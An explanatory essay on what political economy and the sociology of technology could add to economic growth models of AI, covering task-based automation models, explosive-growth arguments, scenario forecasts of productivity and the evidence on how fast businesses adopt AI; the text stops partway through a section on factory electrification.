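# What political economy and the sociology of technology would add to AI growth models

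## How growth models forecast the effects of AI and what they omit

A growth model is a set of equations that calculates an economy's output over time from its labor, capital (machines, buildings, software) and technology. Economists use these models to explain, for example, why output per person in the richest countries has risen by about 2 percent a year for more than a century. In the past decade, they have adapted the models to forecast how AI will affect output, wages and employment.

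*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Forecasts at the high end have the world economy doubling every two or three years.

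Two older fields study what happens between an invention and its effects. Political economy studies how power and institutions shape production and the division of income, including who can bargain for a larger share, which firms can set prices, and what governments can tax, permit or forbid. The sociology of technology studies how people and organizations adopt, change and sometimes refuse a technology. Its practitioners hold that users, managers and regulators help decide what a technology becomes, alongside the engineers. Neither field usually produces an estimate of GDP in 2030, which is probably one reason the forecasts use so little of their research.

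### Splitting the economy into tasks

Most AI forecasts now start from a task-based model, in which output comes from many tasks and either workers or machines do each one. Examples of tasks include reviewing a contract, taking a patient's history and threshing grain.

For every task, a firm compares the wage divided by the worker's output with the machine's rent divided by its output, and uses whichever is cheaper. Economists call it automation when a machine improves enough to become the cheaper option and the firm switches to it. AI can also make a worker faster without taking over the task. The automation share is the fraction of work done with AI that AI does alone.

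Jones and Tonetti (2026) used this framework in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* to ask how much of past American growth came from automation. A firm automates a task when a machine can do it for the same cost as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker. By their accounting, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's.

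Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. They estimate that the US private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined, between 1950 and 2023. This large estimate rests on weak data, because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks machines took over in which year. They call this measurement "heroic" and mark the paper as preliminary.

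### Why tasks that still need people hold output back

The most important assumption is how well one task can substitute for another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above one, having plenty of one task makes up fairly well for a shortage of another. Below one, it makes up for the shortage poorly, and the tasks are called complements. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnosis still needs someone to perform surgery.

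Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity at 0.5, and Jones and Tonetti set it lower. Published estimates range from below one to above one, so the choice is partly a matter of judgment.

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and AI makes half of all tasks, measured by cost, instant and free while the amount of everything else stays the same. Output doubles but rises no further. If AI does this to 90 percent of tasks, output rises tenfold. If it does this to 2 percent, output rises by 2 percent. Workers who leave the free tasks can move to the remaining ones, which raises the limit on output but doesn't remove it.

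Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that limit output in this way weak links. They simulate two scenarios. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In the second, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and growth in the model accelerates without limit, so that incomes become infinite around 2060. Even in this scenario, the explosion occurs only once machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains come late.

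Growth models use the same equations whether a task remains a weak link because no machine can do it or because a legislature, a profession or customers insist on a human.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) includes "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society reserves for people even when machines could do them. Enough of these jobs can keep labor scarce, so that wages keep rising after full automation becomes technically possible. Korinek and Suh also found that slowing automation down can bring workers significant gains, though it means giving up a growing fraction of output. In their model, "society" makes this choice. Political economists could study which groups would push for it and whether they would win.

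### How reinvested output could make growth explosive

Explosive growth means the world economy growing at about ten times its recent rate, usually 30 percent a year or more. Since 1900 the world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30 percent it would double every two or three years, as Davidson (2021) explains in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*.

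In an ordinary economy, reinvestment alone cannot do this. Firms invest part of their output in new machines, but the workforce grows slowly. With fewer workers to run each machine, each new one adds less output than the one before.

In the simplest case in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023), machines can do all the work. Output equals the number of machines times what each produces, plus a contribution from people that soon becomes negligible. Growth then depends largely on how many machines each machine can build in a year. If each can build half a copy of itself, owners reinvest 70 percent of output, and 5 percent of machines wear out, the stock of machines grows by 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.05, or 30 percent a year. Output soon grows at nearly the same rate, even without new inventions. If the machines also get better at building machines, the growth rate itself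 keeps rising. The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls toward zero.

Critics commonly object that shortages of land and minerals would limit growth. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent and calculate that a fixed supply would keep growth from accelerating without limit, but that the steady rate would still rise more than tenfold. In their formula, steady growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by one minus the share of income going to things that can be accumulated. With technical progress of 1 percent, growth is 1.5 percent if that share is a third and 20 percent if it is 95 percent.

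A second feedback loop runs through ideas. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families in the leading economies began to have fewer children. Davidson's longer study, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), argues that AI systems could restore it by taking the place of the missing people. It concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find, economists' answers implied very low odds of explosive growth, though they were not asked about it directly or prompted to think about AI.

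Growth theory also entered the philanthropy of AI risk through this study. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted a working estimate of when transformative AI would arrive to help it choose between causes. Davidson, then on its staff, checked whether economics gave good reason to dismiss the early dates and concluded that it did not. The same funder supported a review of the arguments by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), *Explosive growth from AI automation*, and funded the research group Epoch AI, according to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*.

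The weak-link modelers and the explosive-growth modelers disagree less than they seem to, because both make growth depend on how fast and how completely automation proceeds. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, contrasts the weak-link papers with a 2026 model by Davidson and coauthors in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model also produces an explosion once no human tasks remain. The speed and completeness of automation depend on more than engineering.

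### From tasks to a number for 2030

Korinek, Jones and their coauthors wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They offer a short formula for AI's effect on productivity, and most of the factors that political economists and sociologists care about can enter through it:

TFP gain ≈ labor share × m × d × a

The calculation starts with all the work that employers paid people to do in 2024, the base year. AI affects a fraction m of that work, the affected task share. People use AI for only a fraction d of the affected work, the diffusion share, so the fraction of all work done with AI is m × d. Using AI lowers the cost of each piece of that work by a, the gain per task, measured in logarithms. The average saving across all paid work is therefore m × d × a. Wages are only part of the cost of producing things, and the rest goes to capital. Multiplying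 the average saving by the labor share, the part that goes to wages, gives the fall in the cost of output as a whole, which is the rise in TFP.

The last step uses Hulten's 1978 theorem. When the cost of one item falls by a small percentage, the total cost falls by that percentage times the item's share of spending. Acemoglu used the same theorem for his much lower estimate, so a large part of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is over the numbers they put into it.

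In the authors' own example, workers receive 60 percent of income, AI affects 30 percent of tasks, people use it on 40 percent of the affected work, and the gain is 0.45, which means that a piece of work costs about 36 percent less. AI then does or assists 12 percent of the economy's work, and the formula gives

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032,

a rise in TFP of about 3 percent. The exact solution is 0.029. It is a little lower because work that gets cheaper takes up a smaller part of spending, so further savings on it count for less.

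Because the formula multiplies these terms, the gain falls by the same amount whether half the firms that could use AI don't use it or AI can do only half as much.

These values come from the middle of three scenarios for the start of 2030. The authors attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say they are not predictions.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected task share (m) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
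| Diffusion share (d) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gain per task (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| TFP above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the preceding year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

GDP rises by much more than TFP because the capital stock also grows. When AI takes over a task, the money that used to pay a worker goes to machines instead, and investors build more of them. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock ends up 13.8 percent larger than it would have been. Because capital receives 40 percent of income, this growth adds about five percentage points to GDP, on top of the three from TFP. Slightly lower employment offsets a little of the gain.

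The forecast therefore depends heavily on how readily investors supply capital, which had to be assumed. In the extreme scenario, the GDP gain ranged from 21 percent if capital is slow to arrive to 43 percent if it is unlimited at an unchanged price.

Even the extreme scenario reaches only about half the growth rate that counts as explosive. It also includes almost no speedup from research, with the stock of ideas ending up just 0.6 percent larger than without AI. The paper treats the research effect as a lower bound because its model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

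From the modest scenario to the extreme one, the product m × d × a grows twentyfold. The affected task share grows by a factor of 2.5, the gain per task by about 2.7, and the diffusion share by 3. How much people use AI on the work it can affect is therefore the largest single difference between a scenario in which AI barely changes GDP and one in which it adds a third to GDP.

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and fed their answers into the model. The median respondent expected AI to be quite capable, with an affected task share of 0.44, but thought people would use it for only 40 percent of what it can do. In the resulting median forecast, GDP was 8.6 percent above the path without AI, close to the substantial scenario.

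### An economy with one decision-maker

Korinek and his coauthors pick a path for AI and compute its effects. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a more ambitious model that joins three modules in a loop so that the equations generate the path itself.

The AI development module turns investment into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better chips and algorithms. The automation module uses effective compute to calculate the fraction of tasks that AI can do and the amount of digital labor available for each. The macroeconomic module then calculates the output that results from this automation, part of which is reinvested in AI.

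In GATE, a single benevolent planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximize the value of consumption over time for a representative household. The model has no competing AI companies, shareholders or voters.

The economist Ben Golub, in a review on Epoch AI's website, pointed out that with sufficiently complete markets the planner's solution is also the market's solution, apart from the spillovers of research. Epoch AI's researchers said they used a planner to avoid arbitrary choices about what the AI market looks like. An optional add-on lets users make the planner underinvest in research, as private firms might.

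But the equivalence holds only where no firm has market power, which is a strong assumption for an industry with a handful of leading companies. Golub gives the example of a market where the winner takes nearly everything. Firms may overinvest early to strengthen their claim on later monopoly rents, which has an effect similar to subsidizing AI research. Golub thought that such distortions, along with taxes and real subsidies, could have large effects on timelines, and recommended adding them to the model as a fairly easy next step. He also objected to using a single constant for how well people and AI complement each other, since that relationship is likely to change as AI improves.

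Epoch AI's own list of limitations is longer than most critics would manage:

- Technology outside AI does not respond to anything in the model.
- All progress in algorithms goes into one number, and data do not appear as an input.
- Displaced workers either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the labor force for good. There is nothing in between.
- The set of tasks never changes, so no new kinds of work appear.
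- There is no market structure. *GATE* therefore cannot address whether a dominant company would hold back a capability or rush it out, and it produces no prices, wages or interest rates.
- There is no regulation of occupations. The authors mention lawyers and judges, whose work the law could protect from automation, and hope to include such rules in later versions.

The models include government in a limited way. Users can cap large training runs, tax hardware or subsidize research, and see how the forecast changes. The models treat each policy as given and fully effective, and leave out how legislatures pass it and agencies enforce it.

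### What the modelers put in and what they leave out

These models do include frictions, such as the diffusion share. In the Korinek and Jones model, workers who lose a job must search for another, moving into an unfamiliar occupation is hard, and wages in office and professional work adjust slowly, so displacement shows up partly as unemployment. In GATE, adjustment costs limit how fast the economy can build compute and other capital.

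Critics can also count slow adoption twice. Korinek and his coauthors kept their values for the diffusion share below the recent pace of adoption of the leading language models, and cite the slow spread of past technologies as a possible reason. Anyone who lowers their 8.3 percent to account for slow adoption is partly repeating a deduction already included in that figure.

Economists are also studying the omitted factors separately. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, presents papers from a September 2025 conference at Stanford. Athey and Morton analyze how a concentrated AI industry could leave a country that imports AI worse off, even when the AI raises productivity. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb model managers who are slow to redesign workflows, leaving very capable AI underused for a while. Ben Jones treats regulatory approval and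 human adoption as limits on the speed of innovation. In the literature on explosive growth, Erdil and Besiroglu name the intensity of regulation and the rate of automation among the key open questions.

The forecasts lack a connection to political economy. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "omits many potentially relevant forces, for example, catastrophic risks, political economy considerations". They also list financial disruptions and business cycles, and say that any of these could be important in all three scenarios.

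The omission takes a different form for each factor. Some quantities have a fixed value that nobody chose with AI in mind. The clearest case is the markup, the amount by which a price exceeds the cost of supplying one more unit. Competitive pricing sets it at zero for every piece of work, including what AI companies sell. Wages and the returns on capital then use up practically all of output, leaving almost no rent (income above what a worker or firm needs to stay in the activity) for workers and employers to bargain over. Yet in the extreme scenario, total labor income is almost the same as it would be without AI, and nearly the whole gain goes to the owners of capital. That gain might be divided quite differently in a world with strong unions or one dominant AI company.

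Other quantities can vary, but the modeler sets them by hand. The diffusion share follows an S-shaped curve toward a 2030 value that the authors choose, and nothing else in the model affects it. Even when cognitive unemployment rises to 18 percent in the extreme scenario, firms keep adopting AI on schedule, with no strikes or parliamentary intervention. Firms also take the automation share as given, because the model assumes that the technology determines whether AI replaces a worker or assists one. Sociologists of technology would dispute that assumption first, since managers and workers often have some say in which of these happens.

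Government is nearly absent from these models. In the Korinek and Jones model, the government only collects a lump-sum tax and spends the money on research. The equations do not include state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions.

The table lists the five factors and the quantity each would change. "Fixed" means the equations imply one value, "assumed" means the modeler picks one, and "left out" means the model does not include the factor itself.

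| Factor | Quantity it would change | Treatment in current models |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining power of workers | Automation share; labor share | Fixed: Korinek and colleagues let competition set wages, with an assumed delay for cognitive workers. *GATE* produces no wages. |
| Concentration of AI companies | Markup on AI; through the price, the diffusion share (d) and the saving that users keep from the gain per task (a) | Fixed at zero markup by Korinek and colleagues. Left out of *GATE*. |
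| State capacity | Affected task share (m), where law reserves work for people; diffusion share (d); taxes and transfers | Left out by Korinek and colleagues. Assumed in *GATE*, where users can impose caps, taxes and subsidies; occupational regulation left out. |
| Adoption lag between invention and use | Path of the diffusion share (d) | Assumed: Korinek and colleagues choose the curve. In *GATE*, adjustment costs slow the build-up of compute and other capital. |
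| Resistance inside organizations | Diffusion share (d); gain per task (a), where old workflows waste part of it | Left out as a cause by Korinek and colleagues; a modeler can only lower d or a by hand. Left out of *GATE*, where one planner decides. |

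## How long new technologies take to spread

Korinek and colleagues model the diffusion share with an S-shaped curve, the usual description of how a technology spreads. Few people use the technology for some years, then use climbs quickly and levels off once most of those who could benefit have adopted it.

Two different processes produce that shape. In one, people copy each other. Every user shows the technology to others, so growth speeds up as users multiply and slows down when almost nobody is left to persuade. In the other, each firm compares cost and benefit on its own. A few firms gain a great deal and adopt at once, most adopt when the price has fallen far enough, and some gain so little that they hold out for years. The curve looks much the same either way, but the difference matters for AI because a price cut quickly brings in firms that were waiting for a lower price and has much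 less effect on firms that were waiting to see how a competitor got on.

The usual equation for the curve is the logistic:

d = c / (1 + e^(−κ(t − t₀)))

Here d is the share at time t, c is the ceiling that use eventually approaches, t₀ is the date when use reaches half the ceiling, κ is the slope, and e is about 2.718. The odds are the work people already do with the technology divided by the work that has yet to switch. At 10 percent, with a ceiling of 100 percent, the odds are 1 to 9. On a logistic curve the odds grow at the constant rate κ, so with a slope of 0.7 they double about every year. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling multiplies the odds by 81, which takes about 4.4/κ years.

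### Hybrid corn in Iowa and Alabama

Zvi Griliches (1957) brought this curve into economics with *Hybrid Corn*. Hybrid seed, a cross between inbred lines, gave American farmers substantially higher yields, but they had to buy new seed every year. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrids in each state and district. This reduced each area's history to three numbers: the date at which hybrids reached 10 percent of their ceiling, the slope, and the ceiling.

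In Iowa, the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed rose from 10 to 90 percent in about four years in the late 1930s, a logistic slope of roughly 1. Alabama started about a decade later, adopted hybrid seed about half as fast, and was on course to level off at a lower share.

Much of Alabama's delay came from the supply of seed rather than from farmers' reluctance. Griliches called hybrid corn the invention of a method of inventing, because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region's soil and climate. Seed companies went first to the places where they could sell the most. Once good seed was on sale, farmers switched faster where it added more profit per acre.

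Sociologists had studied the spread of hybrid seed before Griliches did. Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross (1943) interviewed 259 farmers in two Iowa communities and found that farmers often heard about the seed from salesmen, but that neighbors did more to persuade them to plant it. Farmers also tended to try it on a small part of their land before planting all of it. Griliches argued with the sociologists for some years and eventually called the choice between profit and social influence a false dichotomy. He seems right, since profit explains well why Iowa adopted the seed faster than Alabama, and the influence of neighbors helps explain why adoption took years even in Iowa, where the seed was clearly profitable.

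Griliches measured acres, so a farm that tried hybrids on one field counted only for that field. His curves are therefore similar to the diffusion share, which counts work. Most statistics on AI instead count firms or people.

### First use, number of users and intensity of use

"Adoption" can refer to the date a technology first arrives somewhere, the number of people or firms that use it, or how much each of them uses it. These can progress at very different rates. For example, a hospital might buy an AI transcription tool in 2024, have a third of its doctors using it in 2026, and find that those doctors use it for one appointment in five.

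*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) provides the broadest evidence on when technologies reach different countries. It covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, from steamships and railways to the internet. Records seldom give the year a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from the shape of the later growth in use. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies were adopted much sooner after invention than older ones. Differences between countries in how long adoption took account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person.

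*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Martí Mestieri, 2018) separates when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively it is used there. If two countries' curves for electricity have the same shape but one lies further to the right, electricity arrived later in that country. If the curve is also lower after allowing for the delay, the country uses less electricity than its income and the arrival date would suggest. The paper's measure of intensity includes both the number of users and how much each one uses.

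In "If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?", Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that the gap between when rich and poor countries get new technologies has shrunk over two centuries, while the gap in how intensively they use them has widened. Late arrival accounts for a significant part of the divergence in incomes during the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, incomes diverged because poor countries used the same technologies less.

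The 45-year average is poor evidence that AI will take decades to spread, though forecasters sometimes cite it for that. It includes very poor countries and very old machines, and it measures the time until first use, which AI has already reached in the United States. The second study is more useful because it shows how a technology can arrive almost everywhere early while users still differ widely in how much they get from it.

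### How many businesses use AI

The longest official series on AI use in American business comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau divides 1.2 million businesses into groups of about 200,000 and surveys one group every two weeks, so each business answers once every twelve weeks, as the software developer Simon Willison describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

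In September 2023 the survey began asking whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7 percent said yes at first and about 10 percent did by late 2025. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking instead about AI use in any business function. The measured rate rose to about 18 percent, though businesses had hardly changed what they were doing. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the older wording left out simple tasks such as drafting emails.

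Under the broader question, use rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to figures collected in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. An executive order then made the bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The next two readings were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

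Small businesses dominate these counts because most businesses are small. By October 2026, about 41 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23 percent of those with one to four. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), reports that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. The firms surveyed expected the rate to reach 22 percent within six months, and by July it was just under that.

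Other sources give much higher figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of American businesses were paying for an AI product or service in September 2026. It uses payment data from Ramp, a provider of corporate cards and expense software, whose customers may not be representative of American businesses as a whole. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI.

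Estimates have differed this much before. A Federal Reserve note (2026) cites a comparison of 16 surveys whose estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5 to 40 percent.

Some of the gap comes from the time period, since a firm can pay for a subscription all year without anyone using it in a given two weeks. Some also comes from who answers, since a manager may not know what an employee does in a browser tab, or may not count it as the firm's use of AI. Korinek and colleagues report that in the Census supplement, 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function, but in 23 percent of firms workers used generative AI for their own tasks.

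### Why so much use amounts to so little work

A firm counts as a user in the statistics after using AI once. If four of a law firm's ten lawyers use AI, each for a quarter of their contract reviews, a survey of firms records 100 percent adoption and a survey of workers records 40 percent. The diffusion share for contract review is 10 percent.

Most of the evidence fits this pattern. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of firms using AI do so in three or fewer business functions. Most of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* regularly use AI themselves, but the average is only 1.5 hours a week. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, May 2026) found in a survey of 734 executives that adoption was "widespread but shallow" and that most firms were mainly buying subscriptions.

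Surveys of workers give a similar result. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a national survey that links AI use to detailed occupations and tasks. People use generative AI in a wide range of occupations and tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers use it. Ratings of which tasks AI could help with explain only part of the pattern. Two people with nearly the same job often differ in whether they use it, so something other than the technology's ability must be keeping one of them from using it.

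The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that adoption is growing rapidly, though most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The paper was published in November 2026 but is based mostly on analysis from June. Effects on national productivity appear small so far. Nine in ten executives in *Firm Data on AI* reported no effect on productivity at their own firm over three years, though they expected an average gain of 1.4 percent over the next three.

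Korinek and colleagues set the diffusion share for mid-2026 at 10 percent, a judgment they made after looking at the Census figures. Those figures show that 18 percent of firms have adopted AI, or 32 percent weighted by employment. The researchers chose a much lower share because these firms use AI on few tasks and only some of the time. The 10 percent applies only to work that AI affects, which they put at 14 percent of all paid work. Multiplying the two gives 1.4 percent.

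| What the figure counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in four countries that use AI (Yotzov and colleagues) | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| US businesses paying for AI (St. Louis Fed) | September 2026 | More than 50% |
| US workers employed by firms that use AI (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks (Kent Applied, from Census data) | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
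| Affected work done with AI (Korinek and colleagues) | Mid-2026 | 10% |
| All paid work done with AI (Korinek and colleagues) | Mid-2026 | 1.4% |

A modeler who took the 69 percent as the diffusion share would already be above the extreme scenario for 2030.

Surveys that ask about hours of use will increasingly understate how much AI does as agents take over more of the work. When AI mostly answered questions, an hour of use meant roughly an hour of assisted work, but an AI agent can work on a project for an afternoon after two minutes of instructions.

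### Capability has grown much faster than use

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives a sense of what AI could do if people handed it the work. It uses freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. AI agents attempt the same projects, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

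When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The odds of success rose about 27-fold in a little over a year, while the odds that an American business used AI rose by 56 percent in roughly the same period.

The comparison is rough, since one figure describes the best model on a fixed set of projects and the other describes more than a million businesses. The index also leaves out projects that need regular contact with the client or a team. At a success rate of 41 percent, most projects still fail, and a company that can't tell in advance which ones will fail has to check them all, which may use up much of the saving. Even so, it's hard to attribute the technology's slow spread to its limited ability when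 its measured ability has improved this much and its use has kept growing at the earlier pace.

Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected large improvements in AI by 2030 but no dramatic change in the economy, and some gave slow and uneven diffusion as a reason.

A 2023 survey of AI researchers is weak evidence that deployment will be slow. The median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but expected the full automation of labor only in 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), attributes the later date partly to the time needed for deployment. But the survey defined full automation by what machines could do and told respondents to ignore adoption. Much of the 69-year gap probably comes from asking about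 "tasks" in one question and "occupations" in the other.

### What a slower curve would mean for AI

In the logistic equation, an assumption about 2030 determines the slope, which determines the delay. Korinek and colleagues start all three of their scenarios at a diffusion share of 10 percent in mid-2026, three and a half years before the start of 2030, with a ceiling of 100 percent.

In the extreme scenario the share reaches 60 percent by then. The odds rise from 0.11 (10/90) to 1.5 (60/40), a 13.5-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 13.5 is 2.60, and dividing that by 3.5 years gives a slope of 0.74 a year, which means the odds slightly more than double every year.

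In the modest scenario, the share reaches only 20 percent, so the odds rise from 0.11 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25. The natural logarithm of that factor is 0.81, which gives a slope of 0.23 per year. The odds therefore grow by about a quarter each year.

On the slower curve, the odds still have to rise 13.5-fold to reach 60 percent. That takes 2.60/0.23, or a little over 11 years, until the second half of 2037. The slower curve is 40 percentage points below the faster one in 2030, and it reaches 60 percent almost eight years later. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, so the later figures in the table extend their curves.

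| Scenario | Slope per year | Start of 2028 | Start of 2030 | Start of 2032 | Start of 2035 | Reaches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.23 | 14% | 20% | 28% | 44% | Second half of 2037 |
| Substantial | 0.51 | 19% | 40% | 65% | 90% | Second half of 2031 |
| Extreme | 0.74 | 25% | 60% | 87% | 98% | Start of 2030 |

Even in the extreme scenario, which has a slope of 0.74, adoption takes about six years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, compared with four years for hybrid corn in Iowa.

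A rough check against the Census figures suggests that the United States is following a curve very close to the substantial scenario's, which has a slope of 0.51 a year. Under the broader question, the rise from 17.3 to 24.6 percent of businesses in less than eleven months implies a slope of about 0.50. Under the older question, the rise from 3.7 to about 10 percent in a little over two years implies about the same slope.

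That gives some support to the middle path, but the share of businesses using AI isn't the share of work done with it. If firms that already use AI are using it for more of what they do, the diffusion share is growing faster than the number of firms. Late adopters that barely use it would have the opposite effect. The first effect seems likely to be larger, given how little most current users do with AI and how quickly the agents are improving, but there is no good official data series on how much of their work firms do with AI.

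It will also take time to tell the scenarios apart. By mid-2027 the share would be about 19 percent in the extreme scenario and 12 percent in the modest one, a gap no bigger than the jump that came from rewording one Census question.

The limit on how far a technology spreads also matters. Griliches found that in some areas hybrid corn would level off well short of all the acreage. If law or custom reserved half of the affected work for people, the diffusion share would never reach 60 percent, however fast adoption was.

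### Will AI spread slowly like earlier technologies?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

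They distinguish progress in AI methods from making useful products and from deciding to use them. Each has its own speed limit, and a better model directly speeds up only the first. Someone still has to turn the model into, for example, a product for insurance claims, and insurers still have to trust it and change how they work. Hybrid corn followed a very similar pattern, in which the general method came first and a usable version for each region came years later.

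They expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from Epic, a medical records company, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals used it widely before outside researchers found that it missed about two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. After failures like this, hospitals have good reason to test the next tool slowly, even if it is much better.

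In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think human and organizational change will set the pace, but they criticize people who stop at that point. Clinical trials, for example, take years and would limit how quickly AI could cure diseases, but governments and researchers could try to make trials faster. On this account the lag depends partly on policy, so it is odd for a growth model to fix it in advance.

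The opposing view, which they call technological determinism and attribute to many heads of AI companies, is that sufficiently advanced AI will remove such bottlenecks. A more modest reply, which doesn't depend on superintelligence, is that earlier technologies spread slowly for reasons that may not apply to AI. A factory that wanted electric power had to buy motors and often rebuild, and a farmer who wanted a tractor had to find the money for one. AI runs on computers and phones that people already own, a subscription costs little next to a salary, and improvements reach every user overnight. The cost of a given level of ability is also falling. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. Unlike a tractor, AI can also help people adopt it, by writing the code that connects it to a company's old databases, drafting the training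 material and answering employees' questions about how to use it.

Low cost and existing equipment explain why AI arrived so fast, but they explain much less about what happens afterwards. Buying a subscription is the cheap and easy part. Most businesses in the payment data have already done it, yet the estimated share of affected work done with AI is still around 10 percent. AI also needs a great deal of new equipment, though in data centers rather than on customers' premises. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centers has already raised the price of memory chips and could exceed production capacity for a time.

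The claim that AI can help install itself challenges Kapoor and Narayanan more seriously, because it concerns how intensively firms use AI. No earlier technology could do much of the work of fitting itself into a business. If firms have only a few chatbot subscriptions because they lack programmers and trainers, better agents will remove much of that shortage, and the slope should rise well above 0.5. If firms are held up by liability, by approvals or by managers who don't want to change, better agents will help less, because they can prepare the paperwork but can't give the consent firms need.

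So far the Census series slightly favors Kapoor and his coauthors. The odds of a business using AI grew at about the same rate in 2026 as in the two years before, even though agents improved enormously. But the series measures only whether a firm uses AI, and the effect of agents that install themselves would show up first in how much work firms already using AI hand over to it.

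## How organizations adapt to, reshape and resist new technology

A firm can buy an AI tool in an afternoon and still get little from it for years, because its procedures, contracts and jobs are designed for people doing the work by hand. Changing them takes complementary investment, the spending on data, training and reorganization needed before a technology yields a return. It also takes the cooperation of employees, some of whom stand to lose from the change.

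### Electric motors in American factories

The economic historian Paul David gave the standard example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. Around 1900, two decades after the light bulb, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in American factories (Faster, Please!, *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*). Electricity's share of factory power passed 50 percent only around 1919 and reached nearly 80 percent in 1929 (David and Wright, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, 2003).

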